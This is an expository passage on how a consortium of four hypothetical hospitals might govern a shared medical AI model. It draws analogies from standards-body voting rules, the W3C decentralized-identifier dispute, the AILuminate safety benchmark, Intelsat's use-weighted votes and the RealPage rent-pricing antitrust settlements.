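The hospitals could begin their floor by requiring every version to tell patients with signs of a stroke or crushing chest pain to get emergency help at once. All four would accept that. Dale would then want to add more symptoms and Ash would want to stop there. They couldn't resolve that disagreement with local versions, because the floor applies to every version.

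## Standards bodies: consensus, objections and appeals

A safety floor for the four hospitals would be a single text that all of them had to follow, even the parts they disliked. Standards bodies write such texts for rival companies and countries, whose plugs, web pages and medical devices have to work together. Their procedures apply here only by analogy, because most standards describe products rather than how a model should answer people. A test from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, is a closer comparison because it defines which chatbot answers count as unsafe.

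### Counting countries

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. Both organizations have used a single rulebook since 5 October 2026, the effective date given in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026). The rulebook defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee's leaders judge whether opposition fits that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and under the rules sustained opposition is not a veto.

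The draft then goes to the national bodies for a 12-week vote, and it has to meet two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favor of a draft. The draft fails despite its 70 percent support, because 30 percent of the votes are against it and the limit is a quarter. If six national bodies from outside the committee also vote yes, the nine votes against are exactly a quarter of the 36 cast, and the draft passes. If the committee then makes technical changes, the new text needs another vote with the same thresholds, usually lasting six weeks. Members can appeal decisions by a subcommittee, a technical committee or the technical management board above them.

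Abstentions don't count, and neither does a vote against a draft if the member gives no technical reason. A consortium could usefully require reasons too, but it should not insist on technical ones, because Ash and Dale might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about which mistake is worse.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, also vote by country, but they give large countries more weight. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a CEN standard needs 55 percent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 percent of the population of the countries that voted. CENELEC requires more than half of the votes and 71 percent of the weighted votes, with each country's weight set by a table. In a CEN vote among the 27 EU countries, Germany, France and Spain could block a standard that the other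 24 supported, because they have about 45 percent of the population.

Requiring support from a share of the members as well as a share of the population would help Dale. If the hospitals used CEN's percentages, with patient records in place of population, a proposal would need three of the four hospitals and 65 percent of the records. Ash would have a veto, but Dale would have as much voting power as Birch, which has seven times as many records.

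For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, which are mainly the national bodies of EU countries. The standard passes if the second count meets the thresholds, even if the first doesn't. If only the first count meets them, the technical board discusses the standard, and the Blue-type members decide if the board can't agree. Countries outside the group can help write the standard but can't outvote those inside it.

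Members that vote against a European standard normally still have to adopt it if it passes, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. But if the standard passes only on the second count, members that are outside the group and voted against it aren't bound by it.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no members and doesn't decide by voting. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, even if an employer pays for their time. The group's chair decides whether participants have reached "rough consensus".

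In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick explains that rough consensus requires a group to address every objection, but not to satisfy every objector. A group with a hundred people in favour and five against might not have rough consensus, if the five have found a flaw that nobody can answer. It might have rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against keep repeating an objection that the group has already answered. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly how much support it has without producing a number that anyone can treat as a result.

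Someone who thinks a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made the wrong decision starts with the group's chair and can then go to the area director, who supervises several groups. After that, they can appeal to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. The trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organization, hear only complaints that the rules themselves are inadequate. This process dates from 1996 and gives people two months to challenge a decision.

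Rough consensus would suit Dale better than most voting rules, because the other hospitals would have to answer its argument about the hour's drive, however few votes Dale had. The method works less well when everyone understands the argument but still disagrees. Ash could reply that its emergency department is full, and the chair might find no mistake in either hospital's argument. The chair would then have to choose between them, so the hospitals should care a great deal about who the chair is.

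The IETF also values "running code", meaning working products that show whether a text makes sense in practice. The hospitals could test a draft specification of the model's behaviour in a similar way, by giving two teams of raters the draft and the same hundred cases to judge separately. If the teams often disagreed about which answers complied, the draft would not be ready. AI judges often disagreed when they applied OpenAI's much longer specification, so many drafts would probably fail.

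### Formal objections at the World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are organizations, writes standards for web pages and browsers. Its working groups can proceed despite dissent. W3C's process document (2023) advises groups to prefer the proposal with the weakest objections over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. Groups vote only as a last resort, and each organization gets one vote.

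Anyone, including people outside W3C, can file a formal objection to a decision. It must give reasons and should propose changes that would resolve it. The procedure is then as follows:

1. W3C's staff look for a solution that the objector accepts. If they find none, they must start forming a council within 90 days of the objection.
2. The potential council members are everyone on two standing bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. They vote on whether to dismiss anyone whose participation would compromise the decision, and nobody votes on their own case.
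3. The council upholds or overrules the objection, unanimously if possible and otherwise by simple majority. If two people from the same organization vote the same way, their votes count as one.
4. The council publishes its reasons, which should address each of the objector's arguments. Members who disagree can add a minority opinion.
5. A W3C member can appeal within three weeks. If 5 percent of the members support the appeal within a week of its announcement, all members can vote, and the decision falls if more of them reject it than approve it.

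W3C (2025) adjusted this procedure in August 2025, partly by requiring more votes to overturn a decision when few members take part.

The council can send a decision back but can't write a new one. Objectors also have to convince the council, and W3C's guide for councils warns that a vague claim such as "this is bad for privacy" isn't enough, because investigating every such claim would slow the work and draw more disputes to the council. This requirement is reasonable, though it favours organizations with staff to collect evidence. The guide partly makes up for this by telling councils to consider views that may have been under-represented in the original group.

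Objectors seldom win under W3C's formal procedure. Its public record lists ten completed cases. Councils overruled the objections in five and upheld one, about a standard for making devices vibrate. In three more, everyone eligible to serve on a council agreed to the staff's recommendation without convening a full one, and in the last they passed the decision to W3C's chief executive. The record of completed cases excludes objections that the staff settled earlier, which may have had the most effect.

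### The browser makers lose

In 2021 Google, Apple and Mozilla, which all make web browsers, filed formal objections to a draft standard for decentralized identifiers. These identifiers serve the same purpose as user names or email addresses, but no central authority has to issue them. The draft specified a common format but not the "methods", the rules for creating and looking up each kind of identifier, because the working group's charter had excluded them.

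*Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, Reed and Sabadello's notes from a meeting that autumn, reproduces the objections. Google argued that nobody could judge the standard without its methods and wanted to wait until at least three were ready. A second objector, unnamed but evidently Apple, asked for at least one method that worked across different products. Mozilla complained that the list of methods had more than 50 entries and no practical compatibility. It also objected that some methods relied on a single server, which defeated the purpose, and that others used blockchains that consume enormous amounts of electricity. Mozilla wanted to send the standard back to an early draft stage.

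The working group could reasonably reply that W3C had approved a charter that left methods out, and that the browser makers were now objecting because the group had followed it. The browser makers had also stayed away from the drafting. When members reviewed the charter in 2019, Google did not respond, Apple abstained, and Mozilla objected without filing a formal objection, according to a correction that Philippe agreed to make in *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* (2022). Some people at the meeting still thought the group should listen, and one pointed out that a final review exists partly for those who could not take part earlier. Microsoft, which supported publication, also wanted a method that every product would have to support.

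W3C was then experimenting with councils, and the plan to use one here caused a second argument. Sporny (2021), who supported the standard, reported in the open letter *W3C Formal Objections* that 40 member companies had backed publication and three had objected. The objectors and supporters together held 7 of the council's 21 seats, and nobody had to step aside. Sporny wanted W3C to keep people from both sides off the council and to reject objections from companies that had never raised them with the working group.

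W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) announced on 30 June that Ralph Swick, acting for the Director, Tim Berners-Lee, had overruled all three objections. The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* quotes the reasoning that later work often improves an internet standard, and that "this is a feature, not a flaw." The standard came out on 19 July. The working group's next task was to propose standard methods and show that different products could use them together, which was much of what Google and Apple had asked for.

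The group had reached agreement by leaving the hardest part to others, and the hospitals could easily do the same. All four would sign a specification telling the model to recommend emergency care for "serious" symptoms, as long as each could decide what "serious" meant. That might be good enough if each hospital runs its own version of the model, but if they share one, they would still have to agree on a definition.

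### What W3C changed afterwards

The 2023 process moved decisions on formal objections from the Director to councils. W3C did not adopt the automatic exclusions that Sporny wanted because it could not find a sensible definition of an interested party (W3C, 2023). A narrow definition would miss the objector's coworkers, and a broad one might exclude anyone who had been active on the subject. Automatic exclusion would also tempt people to give their views privately so that they could keep their place on the council. The vote on dismissals and the rule that counts matching votes from one organization only once are compromises.

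W3C still accepts late objections, but it now tries to prevent them. The 2025 process added a formal stage for refining a working group's charter before the members review it, and the charter's developers have to address any comments. If this stage had existed in 2019, the browser makers might have had to argue about methods before the group spent two years on the draft. In *Process CG Update*, Le Hegaret (2025) also listed a proposal to stop members of the two standing bodies from voting on objections to their own body's decisions, though they could still join the discussion.

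A hospital consortium would find it harder than W3C to assemble a neutral council. W3C can draw on people from many organizations, but a consortium of four hospitals has only its own doctors, who all have a stake in the emergency threshold, so it would probably need outsiders.

### Late standards for the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and relies on European standards for much of the detail. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. These standards mostly concern how companies build and check their systems, so they are only partly comparable to a specification of a model's behaviour.

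A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that over 300 experts from 24 countries took part in a meeting in May 2025, and that national committees involved at least 1,000 more people. Slides from 2025 on the website of the Council of the EU attribute the committee's difficulties partly to the complexity and newness of the subject and partly to the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The slides projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply that August.

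On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC paused new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package. Its two main measures allowed a standard to be published after a positive vote at the public enquiry, without a second vote, and assigned a small group of selected experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

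Dropping the second vote saves only about two months, plus the time needed to prepare the final text, since the enquiry lasts 12 weeks and the final vote 8. The ordinary rules already allow a committee to skip the final vote if it accepts no technical changes after the enquiry. The exception therefore matters mainly for drafts that do change, which are the ones a country might want to vote on again.

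The small drafting group drew more opposition. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people opposed handing drafts to selected experts. They had reason to worry, because whoever writes the draft decides what everyone else has to argue against. In the boards' defence, the drafts still had to go through a public enquiry and a vote by country, and a committee of 300 had already missed its deadline. An inclusive standard was also of little use to companies if it arrived after they had to comply with the law.

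In November 2025 the Commission proposed a later start for the high-risk requirements. ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), did not expect the wider package of changes to affect the standards work much. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that month. The drafts were at very different stages. A standard on quality management was the furthest along, having reached its public enquiry in October. The committee projects that the first standards will be ready by the end of December 2026, some 20 months after the original deadline. After publication, the Commission still has to list each standard in the EU's Official Journal before the legal presumption applies.

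### AILuminate and the definition of an unsafe answer

MLCommons, best known for tests of computing speed, has written a standard for what chatbots should not say. Its AILuminate test sends a chatbot thousands of requests designed to provoke dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers, and grades the chatbot from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law.

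The MLCommons working group that wrote the categories included people from universities, civil society, and companies such as Google and Meta, whose models the test can grade. The group seems to have dealt with much of its disagreement by postponing or narrowing difficult questions. An early version in 2024 named 13 categories but tested only seven, so that outsiders could comment before the rest were ready. The full version treats sexual content and specialized advice as hazards that depend on context, because an answer that is wrong for a general chatbot may be right for a medical one.

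The grades also avoid the question of how many unsafe answers are acceptable. Apart from the top grade, which requires fewer than 0.1 percent, they compare a chatbot with a reference score from openly available models. If the reference models gave unsafe answers 4 percent of the time, the grades would be:

| Grade | Share of answers that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | 0.1 to 2 percent |
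| Good | 2 to 6 percent |
| Fair | 6 to 12 percent |
| Poor | Over 12 percent |

Rivals can agree on a comparison like this more easily than on an absolute limit. But "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough for a hospital.

People can't read every chatbot answer, so several AI models grade them together. MLCommons checks these graders against human labels, looking separately at unsafe answers they let through and safe answers they flagged. It also keeps a large set of requests secret so that companies can't train their chatbots on them. The graders can only be as good as the human labels, though, and people disagree about borderline cases.

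The hospitals could use the same combination of written categories, secret questions and tested graders for their safety floor. This would show whether a local version could be persuaded to explain how to poison someone. It would be less useful for the emergency threshold, because testing whether a model resists bad requests doesn't measure whether it warns a worried patient early enough.

### Who can afford to take part

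Standards work takes years of meetings, and most bodies don't pay people to attend. Large companies can assign staff to it, while a patients' group may have one person covering a dozen subjects. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of the European AI committee and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman has also raised concerns about the diversity of the committee's experts and the transparency of the standards bodies.

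Companies that attend a standards committee don't necessarily control it. They compete with each other and don't all want the same text. In Europe, national bodies cast the final votes, so a company with ten experts on the committee has no vote, although it can try to influence the national position in several countries at once. A committee without companies would probably write worse standards, because companies know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards. EU law also requires the European bodies to encourage participation by consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms. The EU helps pay for this, which is partly why trade unions have a representative at the meetings.

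In the identifier dispute, three of the most powerful companies on the web objected and lost, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that powerful companies control standards bodies. But they lost to about 40 other organizations, many of them companies with products that depended on the standard. No group representing ordinary web users had a decisive role on either side.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe found that during the internet's commercial growth, the IETF took longer to agree on standards when more of the participants came from companies. Documents that set no standard did not slow down in the same way. This suggests that companies were bargaining hard over rules that affected their profits, but it doesn't show that the resulting standards were worse for the public.

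Low turnout may be a bigger problem than the number of corporate members. Jia (2025) reports that W3C's members approved the 2025 process, which governs everything the organization does, with 23 votes in support. W3C has several hundred members. When so few take part, a handful of well-staffed organizations can have great influence without breaking any rule. A consortium could pay for a small member's time, just as it pays for computing. Dale might benefit more from having a doctor with one day a week free to read drafts than from a few extra percent of the votes.

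### Standards change slowly

An ISO standard that goes through every stage normally spends at least 38 weeks out for votes and comments: 12 to approve the project, 8 for the committee's draft, 12 for the enquiry and 6 for the final vote. Drafting takes additional time. CEN and CENELEC must review their standards at least every five years. A company may update its model every month, so a specification that describes a particular model's behaviour in detail could be out of date before the members approve it.

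Emergencies are even harder for standards bodies to handle. If a CEN member finds an urgent safety or health problem while a standard is in force or in preparation, the special procedure for amending the standard can take up to four months. By comparison, OpenAI began withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days.

W3C partly avoids this problem with registries, which are lists kept inside a standard or beside it. Members must agree on the registry and the rules for changing it. After that, adding an entry takes little procedure and may not even need a working group. The hospitals could put their general norms through a slow process with objections and appeals, and keep the list of symptoms that always call for emergency care in a registry that two doctors from different hospitals could update overnight. They would have to word the registry's rules carefully, because otherwise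 Dale could move the whole threshold by adding one symptom at a time.

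## Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, an organization of governments and telephone operators, ran a shared network of communications satellites from 1964 to 2001. For most of that time, members that used the satellites more owned a larger share of them and had more votes. Standards bodies, by contrast, count countries, companies or populations when they vote, and ignore how much each member uses the standard. Intelsat is only an analogy for a shared AI model, because its satellites relayed every call in the same way and its members never had to agree on what the calls should contain. But two researchers have proposed it as a pattern for an international AI project, and its voting rules solved some problems that the four hospitals would also face.

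### The agreement of 1964

The United States had the technology to build the network alone. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) explain in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that the country wanted partners because a shared network would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also wanted to reach developing countries, which AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had little commercial reason to serve. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

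The result, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), had two layers. Governments signed a treaty, and each then signed a second agreement itself or chose a telephone operator to sign it. Those who signed the second agreement paid for the satellites and owned them. Each signatory's payment, ownership and votes were set by a single percentage, based on estimates of its telephone traffic. Comsat, with 61 percent, was to pay $122 million of an expected $200 million, while the Vatican, with 0.05 percent, was to pay $100,000. Comsat's share was large partly because the estimates included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

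A committee ran the network. Its members represented the larger owners and groups of smaller owners that had pooled their shares. Comsat, the largest member, had enough votes to win an ordinary decision alone. But for 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and charges, supporters needed at least 12.5 more votes than Comsat held. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes for some decisions needed to get the first global network running.

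| Members voting with Comsat | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia, Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France, West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The Europeans held 30.5 of the 39 votes that Comsat did not have. If they all refused, the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan were too few at first but exactly enough after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore together block a decision for 60 days. The hospitals could adopt a similar rule, requiring three of the four to agree on a new emergency threshold but only two after 60 days. If they split evenly, the side with the larger share of the patient records would win.

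New members could have weakened Europe's position further. They could hold up to 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Comsat would still have had 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 votes, and the new members could have supplied the extra 12.5 it needed without Europe's help. MacAskill and Hadshar report that the committee made most decisions unanimously. Even so, members probably considered who would win a vote when they bargained.

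Comsat also managed the network and selected the contractors, but the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. Ash would be in a similar position if it held most of the votes and also ran the server.

### How use became votes

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty promised a new negotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States". The permanent treaty took effect on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the member states, representing at least two-thirds of the shares, had joined, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). By 1979, a director general who answered to the board had taken over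 management from Comsat.

The new rules, in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), replaced estimates of traffic with measured use:

1. Intelsat took the charges each owner owed for using the satellites over six months and divided them by the number of days they covered.
2. Each owner's share was its percentage of the total for all owners, with a minimum of 0.05 percent.
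3. Intelsat repeated the calculation every 1 March and adjusted the shares when an owner joined or left.
4. Owners whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen.
5. The new annual shares changed the owners' votes from their next yearly meeting.

The formula for the payments was

payment = (new share − old share) × (value of Intelsat's assets − its debts)

with some adjustments for overdue returns on capital. If the net assets were worth $300 million, an owner whose share rose from 4 to 5 percent would pay $3 million.

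An owner that wanted more votes therefore had to use the satellites more, pay for that use and then buy a larger stake. It could not gain influence just by exaggerating, as hospitals can when a server averages their ratings. The treaty also excluded some uses from the vote count, so an owner that used the satellites for ordinary domestic calls gained a larger stake but no extra votes.

### The cap and the double condition

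The permanent treaty capped any one governor's vote at 40 percent and divided the excess equally among the other governors. The board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, an important proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors supported it, and they held at least two-thirds of the votes.
- All but three governors supported it, however few votes they held.

For example, a board might have 21 governors with these shares:

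| Governor | Votes before the cap | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 10.6 |
| C | 6 | 6.6 |
| D | 4 | 4.6 |
| E | 4 | 4.6 |
| Each of 16 others | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Each of the other 20 governors gets 0.6 of A's 12 excess votes. That makes little difference to B but increases the smallest governors' votes by 40 percent.

Suppose A, B, C and D want to buy a new satellite, which requires two-thirds of the vote. They have 72 votes before the cap but only 61.8 after it, so they can't pass the proposal alone. E's support brings them to 66.4, just short of two-thirds. They also need one of the small governors, which brings the total to 68.5.

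If A opposes the purchase, the others have only 60 votes, but they can still pass it if 18 of the 21 governors agree. A therefore needs at least three allies either to pass a proposal or to block one.

The hospitals would have to change the numbers, because in a group of four "all but three" would let any one hospital decide alone. They could instead require either two-thirds of the votes, from at least two hospitals, or the support of any three hospitals, however many votes they hold. Ash and Birch could still pass a proposal together, but neither could block one alone. By the Banzhaf index, Ash and Birch would each have a third of the voting power, and Cedar and Dale would each have a sixth, compared with none under a plain quota of 67.

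### Which questions went where

The weighted board was one of three decision-making bodies. In the other two, every member had one vote, and important decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting.

| Body | Voting | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties (the states) | One vote each | Amending the treaty, expelling a state, advising on rival international systems |
| Meeting of Signatories (the owners) | One vote each | General rules on charges, capacity and ground stations; raising the limit on investment |
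| Board of Governors | By use, with the cap | Building and running satellites, contracts, budgets, specific charges |

MacAskill and Hadshar describe the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each owner one vote.

None of the governing bodies could interfere with another's powers. If the states disliked a satellite the board had chosen, they could object but not cancel the purchase. The board had to consider their view and report the reasons for its response. The owners' meeting had more influence over charges, because the board had to set them within general rules that the meeting adopted.

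Any five owners from the same region could also share a governor on the board, however little they used the satellites, though the treaty limited such seats to five.

This division would suit the hospitals fairly well. An assembly in which each hospital has one vote could set the safety floor and the general rules on when to recommend emergency care, while a board with votes weighted by use could buy computing power. The hospitals would have to keep a strict boundary between the two bodies' powers, because a choice of training data can look like a purchase and still change the advice that patients get.

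Under the treaty, an owner could leave by giving notice. It lost its votes immediately, usually left three months later, and normally still had to pay its share of the commitments Intelsat had already made.

### Other ways of dividing votes

International organizations divide votes in many ways:

| Organization | Votes | What an important decision can require |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Mostly by economic size | 85 percent of the votes, to change members' financial shares |
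| ITER, a nuclear fusion project | By contribution | Unanimity on many questions, including the budget |
| CERN, a physics laboratory | One per state | Usually a majority, though members seek consensus |
| UN Security Council | One per member | Nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members |

The strictest rules tend to protect money, security and the founding treaty. Weighted votes are common where members contribute a lot of money, though developing countries have often objected to them.

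Intelsat was unusual in adjusting its members' votes automatically. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States holds more than 15 percent of the votes, so it can block a change that would reduce its influence. At Intelsat, the US share could fall every March without US consent. A consortium can keep its voting weights out of Scharpf's joint-decision trap by writing automatic recalculation into its agreement.

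### Growth, rivals and privatization

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. By July 1996 it had grown from 11 countries to 139, and the American share had fallen to 19 percent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The members disagreed more about competition than about the voting formula. The permanent treaty required any member planning a separate international system to consult the Assembly, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly could only make recommendations, but private companies had to show sensitive business plans to the organization they hoped to compete with. Many of Intelsat's owners also controlled access to their home markets, so they had a financial reason to keep rivals out.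 Comsat replied that Intelsat already faced strong competition and, unlike its rivals, had to serve the whole world without price discrimination.

The United States authorized private competitors in 1984, and one of them, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat usually worked by consensus among members with very different interests, and some owners complained that it responded too slowly. Its pricing rules also caused trouble, because when competition forced prices down on busy routes, Intelsat had to lower them in developing countries too.

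Many developing countries resisted change because they feared losing affordable service. A country with no cable might depend heavily on Intelsat but use it little, so it had few votes on the board despite having much at stake. Dale would have the same problem if the hospitals based votes on use.

According to a US Senate report, by the late 1990s most of Intelsat belonged to owners that were at least partly private or had committed to becoming so. Intelsat decided to privatize in 1999, and Congress passed a law the next year to advance the process. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) reports that on 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred almost all its financial assets and liabilities to a company in Bermuda, and Intelsat's former owners received shares in that company. A small intergovernmental organization remained to protect service to countries that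 might otherwise go without.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, argue that Intelsat is a useful model if governments want an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They don't argue that such a project is a good idea. They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

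One of their reasons is that Intelsat built a commercially and strategically important technology within a few years, which benefited both the United States and its allies. Its voting rules also gave the leading country control while leaving its partners some influence, perhaps as much as a leading country would accept. And it started quickly because a small group signed a temporary agreement and left the harder questions for later.

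MacAskill developed the idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 Forethought note on a line of research he does not plan to continue. His plan gives the United States 52 percent of the votes and bans training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would win any simple majority vote alone, so its partners' influence would depend on which decisions required a larger majority.

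MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge differences between satellites and AGI. AGI would matter more to armed forces, so countries might share less of the technology. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI, particularly for chips, which should help those allies bargain. But the United States gave up votes in the 1970s when it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. If it expected its lead in AI to grow, it might refuse to promise a later renegotiation, and its partners would then have little reason to accept weak terms at the start.

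A more basic difficulty is deciding what to measure. Satellite use is easy to meter, and a member that uses a satellite heavily also loses most when it fails. An AI consortium could meter questions or computing time, but these would be poor measures of how much a member stands to lose if the model fails. Ash's patients might ask the hospitals' model eight times as many questions as Dale's, even though a late warning would do far more harm at Dale. If votes were based on use and the model's advice suited Dale's patients poorly, they could stop asking, and Dale would lose votes it needed to get the model fixed.

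The harm can also fall on people outside the consortium, such as a fraud victim who has never used the model or a country that never joined the project. MacAskill and Hadshar, who leave the basis for voting shares open, suggest that an AGI project might share benefits with non-members. But a share of the profits would not let outsiders stop a dangerous release.

Intelsat's rules on liability would not help them either. Its owners agreed in 1964 not to hold each other liable for satellite failures, and the permanent organization was later immune from lawsuits. That may have been tolerable when the usual failure was a lost telephone call. If an AI consortium had the same immunity, people harmed by its model might have no vote on how it is run and no right to sue the consortium.

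## Who answers in law: RealPage, the EU AI Act and data protection

Intelsat was immune from lawsuits because governments agreed to make it so. Hospitals, companies and universities can't grant themselves immunity, so the law partly determines who is liable for a model they share, regardless of their own agreement. Competition law also forbids some agreements outright, and cases over such agreements have cost American landlords hundreds of millions of dollars.

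### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords, including some who compete for the same tenants. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products collected private data from these landlords, such as rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage used the data to train models that predicted how many people would apply for an apartment or renew a lease. The software then used competitors' data again to calculate a price for a particular building.

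Some of the software's rules pushed prices up. It used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, and it could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. With a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200, it might recommend $2,300 but never $1,700.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They accused RealPage and the landlords of breaking the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, by agreeing to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software. The alleged violation didn't require a deal among the landlords, because each had its own contract with RealPage and, the department alleged, they knew the software would move their rents together.

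The RealPage case is direct evidence of how competition law may apply when rivals supply the training data for an AI model and then rely on its results. The landlords were not a consortium, though, because they did not own the model or vote on how it worked.

### The settlements

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, and RealPage agreed to follow it during the court's review. The terms are stricter for calculating a price than for training a model.

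| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Calculating a price | Only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease; most uses of rents are banned |
| Location | Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't distinguish areas within the country |
| Floors and ceilings | Each landlord sets the limits, which must work equally in both directions |
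| Following recommendations | RealPage can't require or reward it |
| Meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies, or of trends based on private data |

In the example, a landlord that lets the price go 5 percent above the ceiling, to $2,310, must also let it go 5 percent below the floor, to $1,710. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. An outside monitor checks compliance for at least the first three years.

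Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under the deal. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quotes a critic who said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy." The critic has a point, because RealPage can still train models on rivals' old private data, which may teach a model how tenants respond to higher rents. But last year's leases are much less useful for coordinating prices than this month's vacancies next door.

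The private lawsuits cost the industry more. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court had not decided who was right.

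Landlords were also still settling with state and local governments in 2026. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Two other landlords agreed to settle with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. These settlements bind only the parties, so the legal limits for everyone else remain unclear.

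### What rivals can pool and decide together

The Justice Department says the right limits on data depend on the industry, so other consortia can treat RealPage's terms as a guide but not a guarantee. The department's head of competition enforcement stated the more general principle behind them when it announced the settlement: "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions" (Justice Department).

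Competition law probably allows the four hospitals to pool old records of symptoms and outcomes. The hospitals compete for patients and staff, but Birch would learn almost nothing from those records about what Ash plans to charge next month. They should keep current prices, wages and expansion plans out of the training data and their meetings.

They also need to be careful about what they decide together.

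| The hospitals agree that | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| The model sends everyone with signs of a stroke to emergency care | Low |
| No version goes live until it passes a shared safety test | Low, if the test is based on evidence and doesn't shut out a rival |
| The model sends doubtful cases to the clinic assigned to each district | High, because it divides up the patients |
| All four will cut emergency visits by 10 percent | High, because it limits output |
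| The model recommends a fee based on all four price lists | High, for the same reason as RealPage |

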